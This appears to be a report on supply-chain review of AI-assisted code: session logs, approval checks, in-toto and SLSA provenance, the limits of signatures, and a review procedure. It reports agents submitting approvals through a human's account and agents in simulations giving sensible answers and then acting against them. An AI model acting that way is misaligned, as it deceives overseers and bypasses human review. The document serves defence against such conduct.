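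The review then has to make the session logs usable. The startup's technical lead had about 2,240 session files, nearly all from about one month. Summaries are quicker to read, but *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written ones shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. The paper suggests keeping recent logs in full and simplifying older ones. This saves space but may remove the detail that would connect an old task with a new one.

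Developers have good reason to object to this record-keeping, since their logs may include passwords, customers' details, and ideas they never meant to share. If managers read logs routinely, some developers will probably turn to tools that the company doesn't record, leaving reviewers without logs of that work. Cognition (2026), which makes coding agents, proposes a format that links code to the conversation that produced it while keeping personal information out of the shared record.

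A project could keep such links for years and the conversations for a few months. Reviewers would open a conversation only to resolve a specific doubt, and the project would log who opened it. This protects developers reasonably well, but the conversation behind an early change may have been deleted by the time a later change makes it important.

We don't know how much logs would improve code review. Monitors caught more harmful tasks split into parts when they could read the full history, but the histories were synthetic and the monitors were AI models. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), an interview study of AI-assisted programming, found that developers disagreed about whether seeing the history would affect their reviews.

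A reviewer can run the finished program on an isolated system and record which files it opens and which computers it contacts. These effects are harder to explain away than a log because they show what the program did. EPISTEME compares effects with the agent's declared intent, which caught very little cheating in its test. A reviewer could instead compare them with the project's list of sensitive data and permitted destinations.

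The effects of the build itself are worth recording. A tool called cicd-sensor records them, although its *Attestation predicate* notes that the industry has no settled standard for preserving such evidence. A test run cannot rule out behaviour that appears only on another date, with other data, or on another machine.

### Who approved the change

From 3 October 2026, 71 of the startup's 263 ordinary merges into its main version (27%) rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A person's approval may also mean less than it appears to. An engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first fixed a problem, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals and both changes merged without the fix. Reviewers should put such conditions in a request for changes, which can block the merge.

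A review would need to check the reviewers' independence as well as their identity. The same engineer had AI agents read the diff and draft the review, then checked their findings. *Who Approved This?* points out that a person who works this way may share the agents' blind spots. Approvals from two reviewers who rely on the same model may also be less independent than they appear. The person who gave an agent its task isn't independent either. *Bridging the Gap* treats that person as the author, so under the nuclear quality standard NQA-1 someone else has to verify the work.

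The startup plans to give agents their own accounts and count only approvals from a list of people. It hasn't tested this, but it has tried an easier check. For each merge, a script checked whether someone other than the author had approved the exact version that merged, and whether that version had passed the required tests beforehand. Of the 332 ordinary merges since the team began working under the approval rule, 24 failed the check. Seven of these went into working branches that the rule didn't cover, and the other 17 were exceptions on branches that it did. The script needed only about a thousand automatic queries for all 786 changes in the study.

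Outsiders often can't run this check in full. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examined 30 public GitHub repositories, half of them chosen for documenting their use of signed build records or related tools. Outsiders couldn't read the detailed branch-protection settings for any of the 30, and the study found signed statements for only seven. The project holds the code, the platform holds the settings, and the AI provider may hold the conversations, so even a willing reviewer can end up with only part of the evidence.

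### How provenance links the evidence

Provenance is a record of who or what requested, wrote, approved and built a piece of software. Software systems connect these records using digests, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different digest. An attestation is a signed statement about the file with a particular digest.

in-toto is a widely used framework for making and checking these statements. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement names one or more files by digest, gives the type of claim, and then makes the claim. It could state that a version passed its tests, for example, or that a certain person approved it. Because the match depends only on the digest, renaming a file doesn't break the link.

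Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019), in *in-toto security self-assessment*, explain how the statements form a chain. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps from source code to release, who may perform each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. When one step uses the output of the step before it, the user's computer checks that:

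digest(output of step *i*) = digest(input of step *i* + 1)

If someone replaces the file between the steps, the digests differ and the installation stops. A layout can also require inspections, such as checking that a package contains only source files from the tagged version. This check could have exposed the extra part of the XZ Utils backdoor, unless the dishonest maintainer also controlled the layout.

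An attacker who steals the key for one step can falsify only that step, but one who steals the owner's key can rewrite the whole layout. A project can reduce both risks by requiring signatures from several people. in-toto doesn't specify how to do a step well, so a layout may accurately record a review in which nobody read the code.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a set of industry guidelines that does say which protections a project should have. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, added requirements for writing and reviewing source code. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

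- Level 1 requires a version control system, which stores each version of the code.
- Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and a signed record, made at the time, of how each version came about.
- Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the project's own rules continuously, such as a rule that tests must pass.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

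At Level 4 the agreement has to cover the final version, so an edit after approval needs another review. A project that suspends a rule also loses its claim to continuous enforcement and has to restart that claim from a later version. The startup would have had to restart repeatedly, because for a few days its scripts switched enforcement off before individual merges and back on afterwards.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count towards its two-person review requirement. If an agent submits a change under its own name, two people have to review it. Projects may make exceptions for trusted robots, but only for automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompts probably shouldn't qualify. If the agent uses the developer's account, the platform will record a human author, and the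 change may appear to need only one more person's approval.

These systems connect a version with its history and a release with its source. They don't automatically connect the code with the request that led to it, because SLSA leaves the format of source records to each platform. OpenFab, an open-source project that the TODO Group (2026) describes, tries to make that connection with a signed record that starts from the original request and includes human approvals. Even so, two changes in different repositories would remain unconnected unless their records named the same task or person and somebody searched for that name.

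### What a valid signature proves

A computer checks a signature using the signer's public key, the file's digest and the signature itself, but not the file's purpose. The program that copies customer records every night has the same digest whether the outside server belongs to the company or to a thief, so the check gives the same result either way.

*Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that a valid signature shows which key produced it, but not that a legitimate maintainer was using the key. GitHub's coding agent has signed all its commits since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature shows that a commit came from the agent and that nobody has tampered with it. A commit that the agent made for a dishonest user would carry the same kind of signature.

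More elaborate evidence has the same limit. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system that builds software inside protected hardware and can prove which source code went into a program. The paper notes that this proof identifies the code but does not show its intent. If the source code contains a backdoor, the system builds it into the program and accurately records where it came from.

SLSA (2026) describes a real attack that published 84 malicious packages whose provenance pointed to the correct repository and release process. SLSA also lists three threats that it says its guidelines don't currently address: two trusted people who collude, a harmful change that looks harmless, and a reviewer who approves without reading. A harmful sequence of changes relies mainly on each one looking harmless, so a project could meet SLSA Level 4 and still accept them all.

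Signatures still help a reviewer because they make it hard to substitute a file unnoticed and give investigators a reliable place to start. But a missing signature is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since the packages that pnpm blocked included ordinary fixes.

### A practical order

Maintainers can begin by naming a trusted version, listing the outcomes they most want to prevent, and keeping the original task with each change. Most changes then need only ordinary review. A change should get a deeper review if it affects sensitive data, permissions, build steps or network access, or edits an agent's instructions. SLSA warns against exceptions based on file type, such as skipping review for documentation. The depth of review should therefore depend on what a change can affect, not on its title or file name.

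When a change triggers a review, the reviewer should read the cumulative diff since the trusted version, including earlier changes that seemed unimportant and didn't trigger one. This won't catch harm that avoids every listed area, which is another reason to compare whole releases from time to time.

Suppose a project accepts 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them trigger a deeper review, and each review takes half an hour. Those reviews would take 25 hours a month, nearly all spent on harmless changes. Reviewing changes in batches would reduce the delay. SLSA describes a "merge train", a temporary branch that collects approved changes before they enter the main version together. Reviewers could examine the combined effect of the changes on that branch. Larger batches need fewer reviews but are harder to read.

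During the deeper review, one person could write down what the combined change allows the program to do before reading the tasks behind it, then compare those notes with the stated purpose. One AI reviewer in the Bun rewrite similarly judged the code without seeing the author's reasoning. AI reviewers can help find relevant code, especially with security-focused instructions, but a project shouldn't leave the comparison to them.

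*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) tested a related use of AI, having a model judge whether the evidence in a pull request matched the change. The system agreed with human labels 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of evidence, which fell short of the 80% target. The two human raters also agreed only weakly with each other, so people may need clear written criteria too.

If the effect and the purpose don't match, a named person should explain why. Knowing who started a task isn't enough, since that person may not understand the result. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written changes, compared with 14.6% for changes written by people. The explanation should come from a person rather than the agent, because agents in the Mythos 5 simulations often gave sensible answers and then acted against them.

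When a change doesn't match its description, the reviewer should ask what the change is for. Most mismatches will be mistakes or poor descriptions, so asking is fairer than accusing the author. People can lie, so the reviewer should also check the answer against something outside the code, such as who pays for a server that receives customer records. If nobody can explain the mismatch, the project should leave the change out.

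The evidence for these measures is uneven. In the table, "proposal" means that the studies discussed here did not measure whether the step helps people detect harmful sequences.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Read the cumulative diff | Tested with AI reviewers on harmful sequences |
| Tell reviewers to look for security problems | Tested with people on single changes and AI reviewers on sequences |
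| Have a monitor read agents' records | Tested mainly on synthetic records |
| Check that approvals and tests apply to the merged version | One startup ran the check once |
| Compare a release's origin with earlier releases | Tested on current packages and past attacks |
| Wait a day before installing a release | Calculated from past attacks |
| Trigger deeper review in sensitive areas | Proposal |
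| Compare the combined effect with the stated purpose | Proposal |
| Require an accountable person to explain a mismatch | Proposal |
| Give agents separate accounts and count only people's approvals | Proposal |
| Review agents' instruction files before they merge | Proposal |

Many volunteer projects could not follow this whole procedure. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) scanned 3,248 repositories and found that only 15.1% required at least one reviewer's approval before a merge. A project with a single maintainer has no second person to review changes.

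Platforms could do much of the routine work by preserving history, signing records, and checking that approvals match the final version. Companies that depend on a volunteer project could review its combined changes before adopting a release and send the maintainers specific questions. Most of the work would then fall to organisations with the resources to do it, although maintainers would still have to answer the questions.

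### When the attacker owns the project

Most of these measures depend on the project's owner wanting to find harmful work. A malicious owner chooses the trusted version, writes the triggers, appoints the approvers and holds the key to the in-toto layout. The person who has to explain a mismatch is the owner or somebody the owner picked. An owner could meet every requirement up to SLSA's Level 3 alone, and Level 4 with one accomplice. According to SLSA, its controls can't directly prevent a producer from deliberately making harmful software.

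Protection then has to come from outside the project. SLSA suggests that users consider whether a project has many active users who might notice bad code, or whether its producer has legal or reputational reasons to behave well. If the source code is public, users can read it, compare it with the release, and test the program in isolation. They can also limit which files and computers the program can reach.

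Criminals who build a tool for their own use do not have to publish anything. If they don't, only the AI provider and any platform that hosts the work might notice the tool before the criminals use it.
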